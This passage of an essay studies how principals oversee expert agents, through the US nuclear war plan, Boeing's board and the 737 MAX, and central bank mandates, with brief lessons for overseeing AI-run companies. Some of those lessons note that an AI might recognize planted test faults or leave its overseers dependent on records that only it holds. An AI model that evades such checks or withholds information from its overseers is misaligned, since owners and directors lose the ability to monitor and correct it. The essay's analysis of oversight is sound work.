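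That version was the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which the United States completed in December 1960. The president and the secretary of defense issued guidance on what a nuclear attack should achieve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, turned the guidance into a targeting policy. A planning staff in Omaha, Nebraska, then chose the targets, worked out how many weapons each needed and assigned bombers and missiles to deliver them. General Thomas Power directed that staff while also commanding the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force organization that would deliver most of the weapons. A longer target list gave SAC a stronger case for more bombers.

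### How 75% became 97%

The guidance started with Study 2009, a secret study by a team under General Hickey. The team compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and a mixture of the two, and concluded that the mixture should allow the United States to "prevail". It also estimated that the forces planned for 1963 could deliver weapons to each target with an assurance of 75 to 90%. Eisenhower approved the mixture on 12 February 1960. He set a minimum assurance of 75% that a weapon would reach each bomb release line, the point where an aircraft drops its bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961) describes these steps. It is the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, which the political scientist Scott Sagan published in 1987.

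In August 1960 the Chiefs wrote the president's decision into their targeting policy and added standards for damage. The Omaha staff then went through more than 80,000 potential targets and kept 3,729 installations. Many stood close together, so 1,060 aim points covered them all. (SAC's own history gives 1,043.)

The planners ranked the installations by points. SAC already had one points system for military targets and another for cities, but the two did not fit together mathematically, so the planners invented a third. Admiral Arleigh Burke, in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, called the new points an arbitrary judgement with "no real mathematical validity". Burke led the Navy, which was competing with the Air Force for money and missions, so he had reasons to look for faults. But Eisenhower's inspector reached a similar view of the calculations.

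The planners also decided how far to exceed the president's minimum. The assurance in the finished plan averaged 85%, according to the Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). The planners sought as much as 97% for the first 200 aim points, according to evidence from David Rosenberg's "The Origins of Overkill" (1983) in the National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

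Those extra percentage points require many more weapons. If each weapon independently had an even chance of getting through, for example, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives would be 1 − 0.5ⁿ. That is 75% for two weapons, 87.5% for three, and just under 97% for five, with the fifth weapon adding only about three points. Burke made the same complaint about "the flat part of the curve". The measure also covers only the chance that at least one weapon arrives. With five weapons, an average of 2.5 would arrive, and the surplus explosions would kill more people and spread more fallout without affecting the score.

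The planners had little reason to limit how many weapons they used. *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS* (Blouin and Ingelido, 1960) set out the staff's working rules, including a rule to use only as many weapons as the desired destruction required. But other rules assigned every available force a part in the attack. Bombers that needed more preparation were to be sent both against targets already on the list, to raise the assurance of destruction, and against less important ones. Since every weapon would be used anyway, the planners gave up nothing by seeking higher assurance. An officer representing the Pacific Command complained in 1961 that the method led planners to find a use for every available weapon and put them all into the largest possible first strike.

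With at least 14 hours to prepare, the force could launch 3,267 weapons. Burr cites an estimate by the journalist Fred Kaplan that a strike on that scale would have killed 285 million people.

### Damage the planners did not count

The damage criteria, a proxy for whether a target could still function, inflated the plan even more directly than the assurance figures did. To meet the criteria for a city like Nagasaki, planners needed three 80-kiloton weapons, according to the National Security Archive. Together, those weapons would have more than ten times the explosive power of the bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945.

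The planners counted mainly blast damage. Army and Navy commanders wanted them to count fire and radiation too, which would have let fewer weapons meet the same standard. Leaving out fire also lowered the estimates of how many people would die. Burke also noticed that the damage SAC classed as "moderate" looked "pretty severe" in its example photographs.

The Chiefs did limit radioactive fallout, to protect friendly and neutral countries near the targets. Planners calculated the dose at selected places and kept it down by setting many weapons to explode in the air, where they produce less fallout than on the ground. But they assumed that one weapon would explode at each aim point, although they were sending several to many of them. They also left out fallout from Soviet weapons. Strategic Air Command's historians recorded that the plan stayed within the limits. *New Evidence on the Origins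 of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) reports that their history of the first plan, declassified later, indicated the opposite.

For the next plan, the Chiefs required the staff to add up the fallout from successive weapons. The planners used smaller weapons and set them to explode as high as they could, but under some conditions the doses still exceeded the limits. In June 1962 the Chiefs approved the plan anyway, asked the planners in Omaha to keep trying to lower the doses, and had their own staff reconsider the limits. Everyone concerned now knew that the plan exceeded the limits, but the Chiefs did not enforce them because they were unwilling to give up a plan they wanted.

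### An inspection and an approval

Burke had foreseen much of this. Eisenhower met his defense officials in 1960 to decide who should write the plan. He considered this a procedural question and expected the Chiefs to check the result. Burke replied, according to his notes of the meeting (Office of the Historian, *Draft Memorandum for the Record*), that if the Chiefs' organization could not make the plan, it would have great difficulty checking it, especially in a hurry. He also expected SAC to produce an entirely different target list from the one the Chiefs' staff would have made.

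That November Eisenhower sent his science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha with two other scientists. One of them, George Rathjens, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that he understood the Navy had prompted the visit. So the president learned about one of his services partly because a rival service wanted him to. An owner whose AI systems all report through the same channel has no one in Burke's position to warn her.

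The scientists heard three days of briefings. The staff had stressed how objective its procedure was and how much work its computers did. Kistiakowsky (1960) reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many steps depended on judgement that the points and machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". Staff had worked out two important parts of the plan by computer and then redone them by judgement.

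He also found that Study 2009, which the staff was following closely on Eisenhower's orders, had been based on SAC's earlier war plans. The president had approved aims that came, through a committee, from the organization he was trying to direct. Because the staff had obeyed its instructions, a check on its compliance could not have revealed this.

Kistiakowsky thought the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and advised Eisenhower to put it into effect, but he wanted a review of the instructions and methods before the next plan. He worried particularly about later plans for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack. Bad arithmetic did little harm while planners had weapons to spare, but with fewer weapons it could lead them to waste some and could also produce "evidence" that the country needed more.

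Defense Secretary Thomas Gates and the Chiefs went to Omaha on 1 and 2 December and approved the plan based on Power's presentation, without studying the plan itself. Burke thought the approval was justified because naval officers had worked on the plan, and everyone present agreed that it improved on the separate plans it replaced. The officials had a veto and several experts who could have told them what to ask, but they had little time, and the final target list was not yet available.

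### McNamara gets five options

In September 1961, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed Kennedy on 14 "options". They differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and so in how many weapons they could launch. The president could hold back certain strikes in Eastern Europe, and could in principle order the force not to attack cities directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned that carrying out only part of the plan involved "grave risks", because later attacks depended on earlier ones and nobody could quickly rework the plan after the order went out. Kennedy could refuse to use the plan, but he had little else ready.

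The Chiefs had serious reasons. About 800 of some 1,000 aim points were military, and many lay near cities. Fallout would kill millions even if no weapon were aimed at a city, and the Soviet government might not recognize the attack as limited. They also feared that a plan with many branches would fail after a Soviet strike had wrecked communications.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted choices anyway. Power told the Chiefs more than once in 1961 that the existing guidance would do for the next plan, and offered to proceed with it if nothing new arrived by 1 August. The new guidance reached him on 30 October. It divided the attack into three tasks, which were to strike nuclear forces, then other military targets outside cities, then military and industrial targets in cities. Five options combined these tasks, two of them for striking first on warning of a Soviet attack.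 The staff also had to make it possible to spare China or any Soviet ally.

McNamara got much of what he had asked for, and his civilians had changed the structure of the plan. It now took about eight months to prepare, twice as long as the first one. But the detailed guidance favoured the largest attack. If the options competed for the same forces, planners were to give priority to the fifth, which carried out all three tasks. The guidance also called for a 90% expectation of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and similar targets, and it set no maximum. Burr explains that reaching 90% meant assigning several weapons to an aim point. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to the area around Moscow.

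In August 1962 the forces committed to the new plan could deliver 3,419 weapons, slightly more than the old plan's largest attack, even without the forces under NATO's commander in Europe. McNamara's options did not prevent this increase, which came from a growing stockpile. One insider later called the result "five choices for massive retaliation".

Strategic Air Command's historians wrote that the staff presented the new plan to McNamara "in part", the day after the Chiefs had approved it. He accepted it without revision and later praised Power and his staff. He might have learned little more that day from seeing the whole plan, because the basic document was a mass of timing sheets, one for each bomber or missile flight. A reader could not use them to judge whether a weapon was necessary without already knowing what it was for.

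He might have learned this from an independent test. The Navy had run its own war game of the first plan in 1961. Power disputed its assumptions and complained that outside civilians had seen secrets about SAC's strengths and weaknesses. He stopped the war games that his own staff was playing by hand, had the material destroyed, and asked the Chiefs to stop other commands from gaming SAC's forces. The Chiefs still let commanders evaluate the parts of the plan that concerned them, but barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. Power may have been sincere about security, but the decision removed one of the few sources of information outside his control.

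### The long wait for a smaller attack

Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, heard their first briefing on the plan in January 1969. Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, writes that the attack options startled them, partly because no president could credibly threaten to use them in a crisis over, say, the Middle East. By 1971 even the smallest of the five options required about 3,200 weapons, nearly as many as the whole attack that had alarmed Eisenhower. A choice among the five could therefore offer little, although the weapon counts do not measure destruction precisely, because some of the weapons were smaller warheads that shared a missile.

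Kissinger asked for smaller attack options and commissioned studies, and in March 1970 he flew to Omaha for briefings at SAC. He came away doubtful about "limited" options that used an enormous number of missiles. SAC's commander, General Bruce Holloway, reported afterwards that the briefings had gone well and that his staff had "deliberately" not gone into certain aspects of the plan, so Kissinger could not examine them. In 1973 Philip Odeen, a member of Kissinger's staff, said nuclear planning had been out of the president's control for too long.

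Progress came after Defense Secretary Melvin Laird set up a Pentagon panel in 1972. Its chairman, John Foster, the department's director of research and engineering, could get answers that Kissinger's staff could not. The panel proposed selective and limited attacks alongside the large ones. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering a wide range of limited options. James Schlesinger, by then defense secretary, turned it into more detailed guidance that April, and a new plan took effect early in 1976, seven years after Nixon's first briefing.

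Schlesinger's guidance repeated an earlier mistake by specifying the large attacks in detail and the limited ones only in general terms. It allowed damage expectancies of 90% or more, which required planners to strike some targets more than once, and the criteria still ignored damage from fire. Burr describes the Pentagon's effort to meet the demand for options as "not altogether successful". Part of the trouble was reluctance in Omaha, but an earlier study had also found that American command centres lacked the combination of survivability and capability needed to run a limited nuclear war. A president might therefore have had plans for small attacks but no reliable way to direct them.

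Jimmy Carter's officials reviewed targeting again, and in July 1980 he signed Presidential Directive 59, asking for plans that leaders could adapt during a war and putting more weight on Soviet military forces and command centres. Carter's targeting guidance also gave less importance to destroying the factories and other resources the Soviet Union would need to recover. Burr's 2007 account dates usable limited options to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so Carter's administration got some of what Nixon had requested. But Directive 59 was still guidance, and the planners in Omaha continued to decide which targets and how many weapons would satisfy it.

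### Civilians look at the targets

In a review that began in 1989 under Defense Secretary Dick Cheney, the Pentagon civilian Franklin Miller and a small staff examined whether the targets and weapons in the plan followed from what presidents had asked for. Such a review takes longer than writing a directive, and it requires people who understand damage criteria well enough to argue about them.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reports that senior Pentagon civilians finished the review with little White House involvement, and that the Joint Chiefs endorsed it. The war planners had already removed targets in Eastern Europe and were to make further changes in the next plan. General Lee Butler, who by then commanded SAC, was also checking targets and weapons against presidential directives. He called this "my sanity check" on why a target needed to be struck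 and how many weapons to use.

It is hard to judge how much of this success belongs to the civilians. The Soviet bloc was collapsing, and Eastern European targets no longer made sense. Butler was also an unusual commander, who spoke of the plan's "grotesque excesses". The National Security Archive cautions that secrecy hides whether his reforms lasted. Still, the review covered decisions that earlier presidents had left to the officers in Omaha.

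### Who should decide the means?

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is the classic defence of military autonomy. Huntington thought political leaders should set the ends of military action and leave the means to a professional officer corps, which would stay out of politics in return. He expected civilians to get both obedience and competence from this division, and neither if they interfered in military work.

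Eisenhower came close to following this advice in 1960. He chose a mixture of targets and a minimum assurance, and regarded the rest as procedure. A defender of the officers can say that they did their part of the job but Eisenhower gave them inadequate guidance. "Prevailing" in a nuclear war is too vague an aim for a planner, and setting a minimum without a maximum invites excess. Someone had to fill the gaps, and Kistiakowsky confirmed that the staff was following its directives. As late as 1973, a SAC commander said he would need a presidential directive to design limited options.

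This defence works fairly well for the first plan, which the staff wrote in about four months, but it is weaker for the years that followed. When civilians tried to fill the gaps themselves, Power argued for keeping the old guidance, and Holloway's briefers withheld parts of the plan from the president's adviser. The guidance was also vague partly because it came from SAC's own earlier plans, and this suited SAC.

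Huntington's division between ends and means has a more basic difficulty here, because choosing the means also settled many of the ends. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the first plan put communist countries on a single list to be attacked, whether or not they were at war with the United States. Whether to kill tens of millions of people in a country that has not joined a war is plainly a political question, but officers in Omaha had answered it while drawing up a target list.

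Peter Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), treats civilians as principals and officers as their agents, much as Aghion and Tirole treat owners and managers. Officers do what civilians want when they expect to be caught and punished for doing otherwise. The nuclear case fits this model well. Secrecy and technical complexity made officers hard to monitor, and they risked little by resisting. Power, for example, argued against new guidance, and McNamara praised him.

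Feaver also holds that civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers may warn that a policy is foolish, but they should not quietly replace it with a better one. Kissinger may well have been wrong about limited nuclear war. Some of his own advisers feared that it would make leaders overconfident, and the director of central intelligence pointed out that the Soviet Union could escalate through a misunderstanding. Those were good reasons to argue with Kissinger, but they did not entitle Holloway's staff to decide what he could know about the plan. If Feaver is right, a plan that follows civilian wishes more closely shows better civilian control, even if it makes war more likely.

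Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) goes further than either of them. He studied Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion, and argued that they succeeded in war because they persistently questioned their generals about operational detail while keeping the final decision. The SIOP supports his point about detail. Its excess came from the assurance scale, the damage criteria and the rule that every weapon got a target, so nobody could have found it by reading Eisenhower's 75% figure.

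But the leaders Cohen studied were fighting wars, and their generals could not hide lost battles from them. Nobody has ever carried out the SIOP, so its overseers had to get evidence from war games, rival services and inspectors. A leader can also have someone else ask the questions. Kistiakowsky took only three days to discover how little the calculations mattered, but he reported two months before Eisenhower left office, and someone had to go back and check what changed.

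Persistence alone is not enough, and because Cohen chose successful leaders, it is easy to miss the cases where persistence failed. Kissinger pressed for smaller options for five years before Nixon signed the directive. Miller's staff could examine the targets themselves, and the commander in Omaha also wanted fewer targets.

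## Corporate boards: approving and monitoring work the directors cannot do

Company directors approve plans that other people have written, as McNamara did with the war plan, and most do it part-time. Boeing's board, for example, meets about every two months. Nobody expects its members to know how to design a wing, but they appoint the chief executive, approve new aircraft and answer to shareholders for the results.

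*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) gives the standard account of how directors can control work they cannot do themselves. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. In most large companies, managers initiate and implement decisions, and directors ratify and monitor them. In August 2011, for example, Boeing's managers proposed fitting new engines to the 737 airliner. The board ratified the proposal, which became the 737 MAX. Engineers and factory workers implemented it, and the board was supposed to monitor their work.

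The division protects the people whose money is at stake. A shopkeeper who orders the wrong stock pays for the mistake herself, but a corporate manager who makes a mistake loses mostly other people's money, so someone else should approve the manager's plans and check the results. Fama and Jensen found the same arrangement in mutual insurers, large partnerships and charities.

Fama and Jensen left proposals to managers because knowledge of the work is scattered through a company and hard to pass on. This also makes it difficult for directors to ratify proposals, since they have to judge them without that knowledge. Fama and Jensen thought boards could still do this because directors have help from other people and from markets.

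### What directors rely on

Some of this help comes from managers who disagree with one another. Fama and Jensen expected senior managers with seats on the board to be its best-informed members, and outside directors to settle disputes among them. Ambitious subordinates also have reasons to point out the boss's mistakes. Admiral Burke played this role in the nuclear case. But if copies of one AI model handle a company's pricing, purchasing and safety, three agreeing reports may be worth little more than one. The board could use another supplier's system as a critic, which would help if the two systems tend to make different mistakes and the critic can collect its own evidence.

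Auditors would still be useful because they can confirm a company's balance directly with its bank, without going through the company's own systems. But they also rely on companies having one person make a payment and another record it, so that a thief needs an accomplice. If one AI system does both jobs, someone has to replace that protection. Audits also mainly cover finances, and a company can keep accurate accounts while selling a dangerous aircraft.

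Share prices would remain too, and a low price can attract a buyer who replaces the management. But investors can only respond to what they know. Boeing's shares closed at a record of about $440 on 1 March 2019, four months after the first 737 MAX crash and nine days before the second.

A board can influence a chief executive by threatening dismissal, because the executive fears losing pay and reputation. The threat may not affect the behaviour of an AI system, which has no career to protect. Directors could still replace a bad system with a better one if the new system could take over the work. But if the company's reasons for buying from a certain supplier are recorded only in the old system, the directors may put off replacing it for years.

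Pay has a similar limitation, because software has no obvious use for a bonus. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) traces the modern debate to Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who documented in 1932 that shareholders no longer ran large American corporations. Berle and Means worried most about managers enriching themselves and looked to the law for a remedy. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling shifted attention to private remedies such as financial incentives. Software probably won't spend the company's money on personal luxuries, but excessive growth, another managerial failing that Ma and Shleifer list, could easily persist if the board sets growth as the objective.

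Employees may be the hardest support to replace. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets. The parcel company would still have drivers who notice worn brakes, but it would have no clerk to notice a strange contract. Customers, journalists and safety regulators could fill some of the gap, though they usually see a problem only after it has spread outside the company.

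### A duty to find out

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, software called MCAS acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, for failing to oversee safety.

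Delaware law once required little of directors in this position. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, a 1963 antitrust case, the state's Supreme Court held that directors had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" unless they had cause for suspicion, so not knowing about wrongdoing was a fairly good defence.

Chancellor William Allen weakened that defence in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting it to them. His rule doesn't require directors to know the work themselves, and he quoted an earlier judge, Learned Hand, who had written that directors "are not specialists like lawyers or doctors". Allen left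 the system's level of detail to the directors' judgement and accepted that no system would catch everything.

Allen called this possibly the hardest kind of corporate law claim to win, and later judges kept it difficult. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight shows bad faith. Directors can fail by never trying to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it.

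Few shareholders got past this barrier until the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). An outbreak of listeria bacteria in products made by Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had killed three customers. The company recalled every product and laid off more than a third of its workforce. According to *Caremark Is Not a Chimera*, an account of the case by the law firm Paul Hastings, the shareholders inspected the company's records and alleged that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no process requiring managers to report on it. They also alleged that managers passed on only the good news. Tests had allegedly found listeria in company facilities from 2013 onwards, but the minutes from before the outbreak had no record of anyone raising it with the directors.

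Blue Bell argued that it had complied with federal food rules. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* quotes the court's reply that nominal compliance didn't imply that the board had any system for monitoring food safety. A factory inspection doesn't by itself inform the directors. The court let the suit continue because food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, and directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor such a risk.

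### What Boeing's board did not hear

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this duty to Boeing in September 2021. On the facts the shareholders alleged, Boeing looked much like Blue Bell. No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The risks the audit committee dealt with were mostly financial. The board did not regularly discuss safety and had no rule requiring managers to report on it. When managers did mention it, they passed on favourable or strategic information, such as progress towards certification.

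Employees lower down in Boeing raised warnings, but none of the company's internal channels for safety complaints led to the board. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737, wrote to the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and recommended stopping the production line. His concern was manufacturing, not MCAS, but a board would want to see that sort of report.

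The first crash was a clear warning to the directors, but they did not hold a call about it until 23 November, almost four weeks later, and attendance was optional. By then newspapers had reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the directors that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019 the board decided to postpone any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs. A second aircraft crashed the next month, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

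The board could have asked outside engineers to examine MCAS, or pressed Muilenburg to stop deliveries. Either step would have been awkward and expensive for a company with thousands of aircraft on order, and directors who had heard only from management had little information to justify it. The judge concluded that the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board failed to set up a reporting system and that it ignored the warning, and let the claims against the directors proceed.

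She had not found that the allegations were true. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' facts and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. Much of the evidence was also what the board's records, which the shareholders had obtained, left out. Where the minutes didn't mention safety, the judge inferred that the directors hadn't discussed it, and the directors had no chance to testify about unrecorded conversations.

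The parties settled two months later, before any trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, according to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a later case about the company. So no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith, or whether a better-informed board would have prevented either crash. I am not confident that such a board could have prevented the first, because Boeing's own engineers had underestimated MCAS, and a safety committee would probably have heard their estimate.

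 The second crash looks more preventable, because the directors had more than four months and a public warning.

### An expert committee and four missing bolts

The settlement also changed how the board worked, which gives a rough test of whether better reporting and more expertise would have been enough. It provided for a board committee on aerospace safety, extensive reporting to that committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a chair who was not also the chief executive. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its members were independent of management and had backgrounds in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. Safety came up at every meeting of the full board.

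On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing workers had removed the four bolts that held the plug in place. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back, made no record of removing them and did not have the work inspected.

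The directors could not have learned about those bolts from any report compiled from Boeing's records, because on paper the aircraft looked the same as one whose plug nobody had opened. Li and colleagues' result about identical records applies here too. More meetings or more engineers on the committee would not have helped unless someone looked at the aircraft.

The directors did know about wider problems. Managers had told them about the inexperienced workforce, Spirit's defects and missing tools, and that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. The rate of these errors had stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023, and according to the 2023 report, the company's efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. But managers presented each problem with a plan for fixing it, so the directors could reasonably believe that someone was dealing with it.

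Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn dismissed the case. In 95 pages of their complaint, they described reports the board had received and treated nearly all of them as warnings. The defendants replied that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn agreed that reports of general risks, along with management's response, did not show that the directors had consciously ignored their duty. She treated production targets as a business decision, which courts leave to directors unless the directors knowingly cause the company to break the law.

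That is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay damages, because directors would ask for short reports if long ones made them liable. But it lets a board meet its legal duty with information that comes almost entirely from the managers it oversees. Lawmakers considering Delaware's proposed AI-managed company would have to decide whether that is still acceptable when the manager is software.

After the blowout, evidence came from other sources. Members of the safety committee took part in an inspection of the factory on 18 January. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, ran a special audit and by early March had identified 97 alleged cases of noncompliance at Boeing and Spirit. It also barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX output above 38 aircraft a month. Managers couldn't lift this limit, so it constrained them in a way the board's own targets had not. But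 the FAA had already been regulating the same factory before the blowout, so an independent inspector doesn't guarantee that problems will be caught either.

Some of the board's figures were also hard to interpret. In December 2023, managers told the safety committee that employees had filed fewer reports through Speak Up, a confidential channel for safety concerns, than the year before. The factory might have become safer, or employees might have become more afraid to report. A director would have had to talk to employees to find out which.

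Boeing had one way to test its inspection system without relying on that system's reports. In what it called the Gold Coin programme, staff planted objects inside aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them. A board could test an AI-run company in a similar way, for example by having an outsider submit a fraudulent invoice and checking whether it appeared in the monthly report. The directors would not need to understand the accounts system, because they would already know the invoice was fraudulent. However, the test covers only faults that someone has thought of, and a capable system might learn to recognize the planted ones.

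### How often boards disagree

Court cases come from companies where something went badly wrong. In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) studied ordinary meetings using unusually good evidence: a year of minutes, from between 2007 and 2009, for each of a group of companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The NBER, an American research institute, counted nine companies, 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, its summary of the 2011 working paper. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's own summary gives eleven companies.

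In the working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report how the boards handled the issues in front of them:

| What happened | Share of issues discussed |
|---|---|
| The issue concerned supervision of management | 67% |
| The board saw only one option | 99% |
| The board disagreed with the chief executive | 3.3% |
| The board asked for more information or an update | 8% |
| The board took an initiative of its own | 8.1% |

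The 3.3% understates how active the boards were. A meeting covers several issues, and in 63% of meetings the directors made a request, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once.

Rare disagreement is hard to interpret. A chief executive who expects the board to reject a plan may never propose it, in which case the veto works without anyone using it. The two sides may have argued in private before the meeting. Or the directors may have lacked the knowledge to object, which would leave them with formal authority but little real authority. The minutes would look the same in all three cases. The study did not measure whether better-informed directors disagreed more often, and companies part-owned by a government may not be typical.

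The 99% figure is easier to interpret. These directors could vote yes or no, but somebody else had nearly always chosen what they voted on. Asking for a second option takes little effort or expertise. It would have helped Eisenhower, who received one integrated plan. But if the same system writes both options, it can make one obviously bad.

### Whether expertise helps

In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), Harald Hau and Marcel Thum compared the competence of German banks' supervisory boards with the banks' losses in the financial crisis that began in 2007. These boards are separate from management, and their members appoint and monitor the executives. Hau and Thum used the biographies of 593 board members at the 29 largest banks to score them on 14 indicators of education, financial experience and management experience. Boards with less financial competence tended to oversee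 larger losses, and state-owned banks had both less competent boards and larger losses.

The finding fits the idea that an overseer who doesn't understand a mortgage-backed security can't ask useful questions about it. But the study covers only 29 banks, and many of the state-owned ones had lost their government guarantees in 2005. They had borrowed heavily while the guarantees still made borrowing cheap, and they needed somewhere to put the money. Politicians sat on the state-owned banks' boards, so low financial competence and a troubled business often occurred together, and the study can't fully separate their effects.

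American banks show the opposite pattern. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson, in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and performed worse during it. Those experts may have understood the risks and supported them, because shareholders gain from risky lending in good years while creditors and taxpayers share the losses in bad ones. Riskier banks may also have recruited more experts.

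The two results can both be right. Expertise makes an overseer better at pursuing her own goals, so it protects the people she is supposed to serve only if she shares theirs. Burak Güner, Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found a similar problem in *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2008). When commercial bankers joined the boards of American companies, the companies borrowed more, but the extra loans went mainly to firms with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which suited the lenders better than the shareholders.

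The best evidence on the value of information comes from a rule change after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, when American regulators required listed companies to have more outside directors. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied the effects in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). They judged how hard each company was for outsiders to understand partly by how many analysts followed it and how accurate those analysts' profit forecasts were. Adding outside directors improved performance at companies that were easy to understand and worsened it at companies that were hard to understand.

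Because the rules forced the change, this comparison is less open than the bank studies to the objection that troubled companies choose different directors. It measures financial performance, not safety, but it suggests that appointing independent directors may not be enough to fix an AI-run company. If only the company's own systems can explain its decisions, it is about as hard for outsiders to understand as a company can be. New directors would then need their own inspectors and access to the company's records before their independence did much good.

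## Central banks: elected governments set the target, experts choose the means

Anyone can check whether the Bank of England has met its main goal. The British government wants consumer prices to rise by 2% a year, and the Office for National Statistics, which is separate from the Bank, publishes the actual figure every month. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, can therefore learn the result without asking the Bank, whereas Boeing's directors depended on managers for nearly everything they knew. The law also divides the work more exactly than presidential guidance on nuclear targets did, by having a committee at the Bank set interest rates to meet the inflation target the Chancellor chooses.

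### Independence over goals and over instruments

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994), the economists Debelle and Fischer gave the two halves of this division their usual names, goal independence and instrument independence. A central bank with goal independence chooses its own final aims, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with instrument independence chooses how to pursue its aims, whoever set them. In 1994 New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, while the US Federal Reserve had a good deal of both because its mandate was so vague. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a fixed rate would have neither.

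Debelle and Fischer favoured instrument independence without goal independence. A central bank can bring inflation down quickly by raising interest rates sharply, which deepens the recession, or it can move slowly, so that inflation stays high for longer. They did not want officials who were isolated from politics to settle that trade-off alone.

Their evidence came from 17 industrialized countries. Inflation tended to be lower where the law made monetary stability an objective, and where the bank could set its own interest rate and refuse to finance the government. The rules for appointing governors made no significant difference. The sample is small, though, and public hostility to inflation may explain both the laws and the low inflation.

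### Two laws that divide the work

New Zealand wrote the division into law in 1989, and Britain followed in 1998 with a somewhat different design.

| | New Zealand, 1989 Act | United Kingdom, 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the target | The finance minister and the governor, in a public agreement | The Treasury, at least once a year |
| Who sets interest rates | The governor | A committee of nine |
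| If the bank misses | The government could dismiss a governor for inadequate performance against the target | The governor writes an open letter if inflation is more than one point from target |
| Override | The government could order a different economic objective, with new targets within 30 days | The Treasury may give directions in "extreme economic circumstances" |

The *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. Parliament left the Treasury to define "price stability" in a yearly letter called the remit. According to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters*, a governor who has to explain missing the inflation target in an open letter must give the reasons, the action the committee is taking, how long inflation should take to return to target, and the trade-off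 the committee has made between inflation and output. If inflation is still more than a percentage point from target after three months, the governor writes again.

Governments have also changed these goals. New Zealand's Labour government put employment on a par with price stability in 2019, and its successors reversed this in 2023 (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025, *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*). An owner who can no longer revise her company's goals has lost this form of control.

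Section 19 of the Act, in *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998), gives the British government a veto. After consulting the governor, the Treasury may issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require it. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. While the order is in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply.

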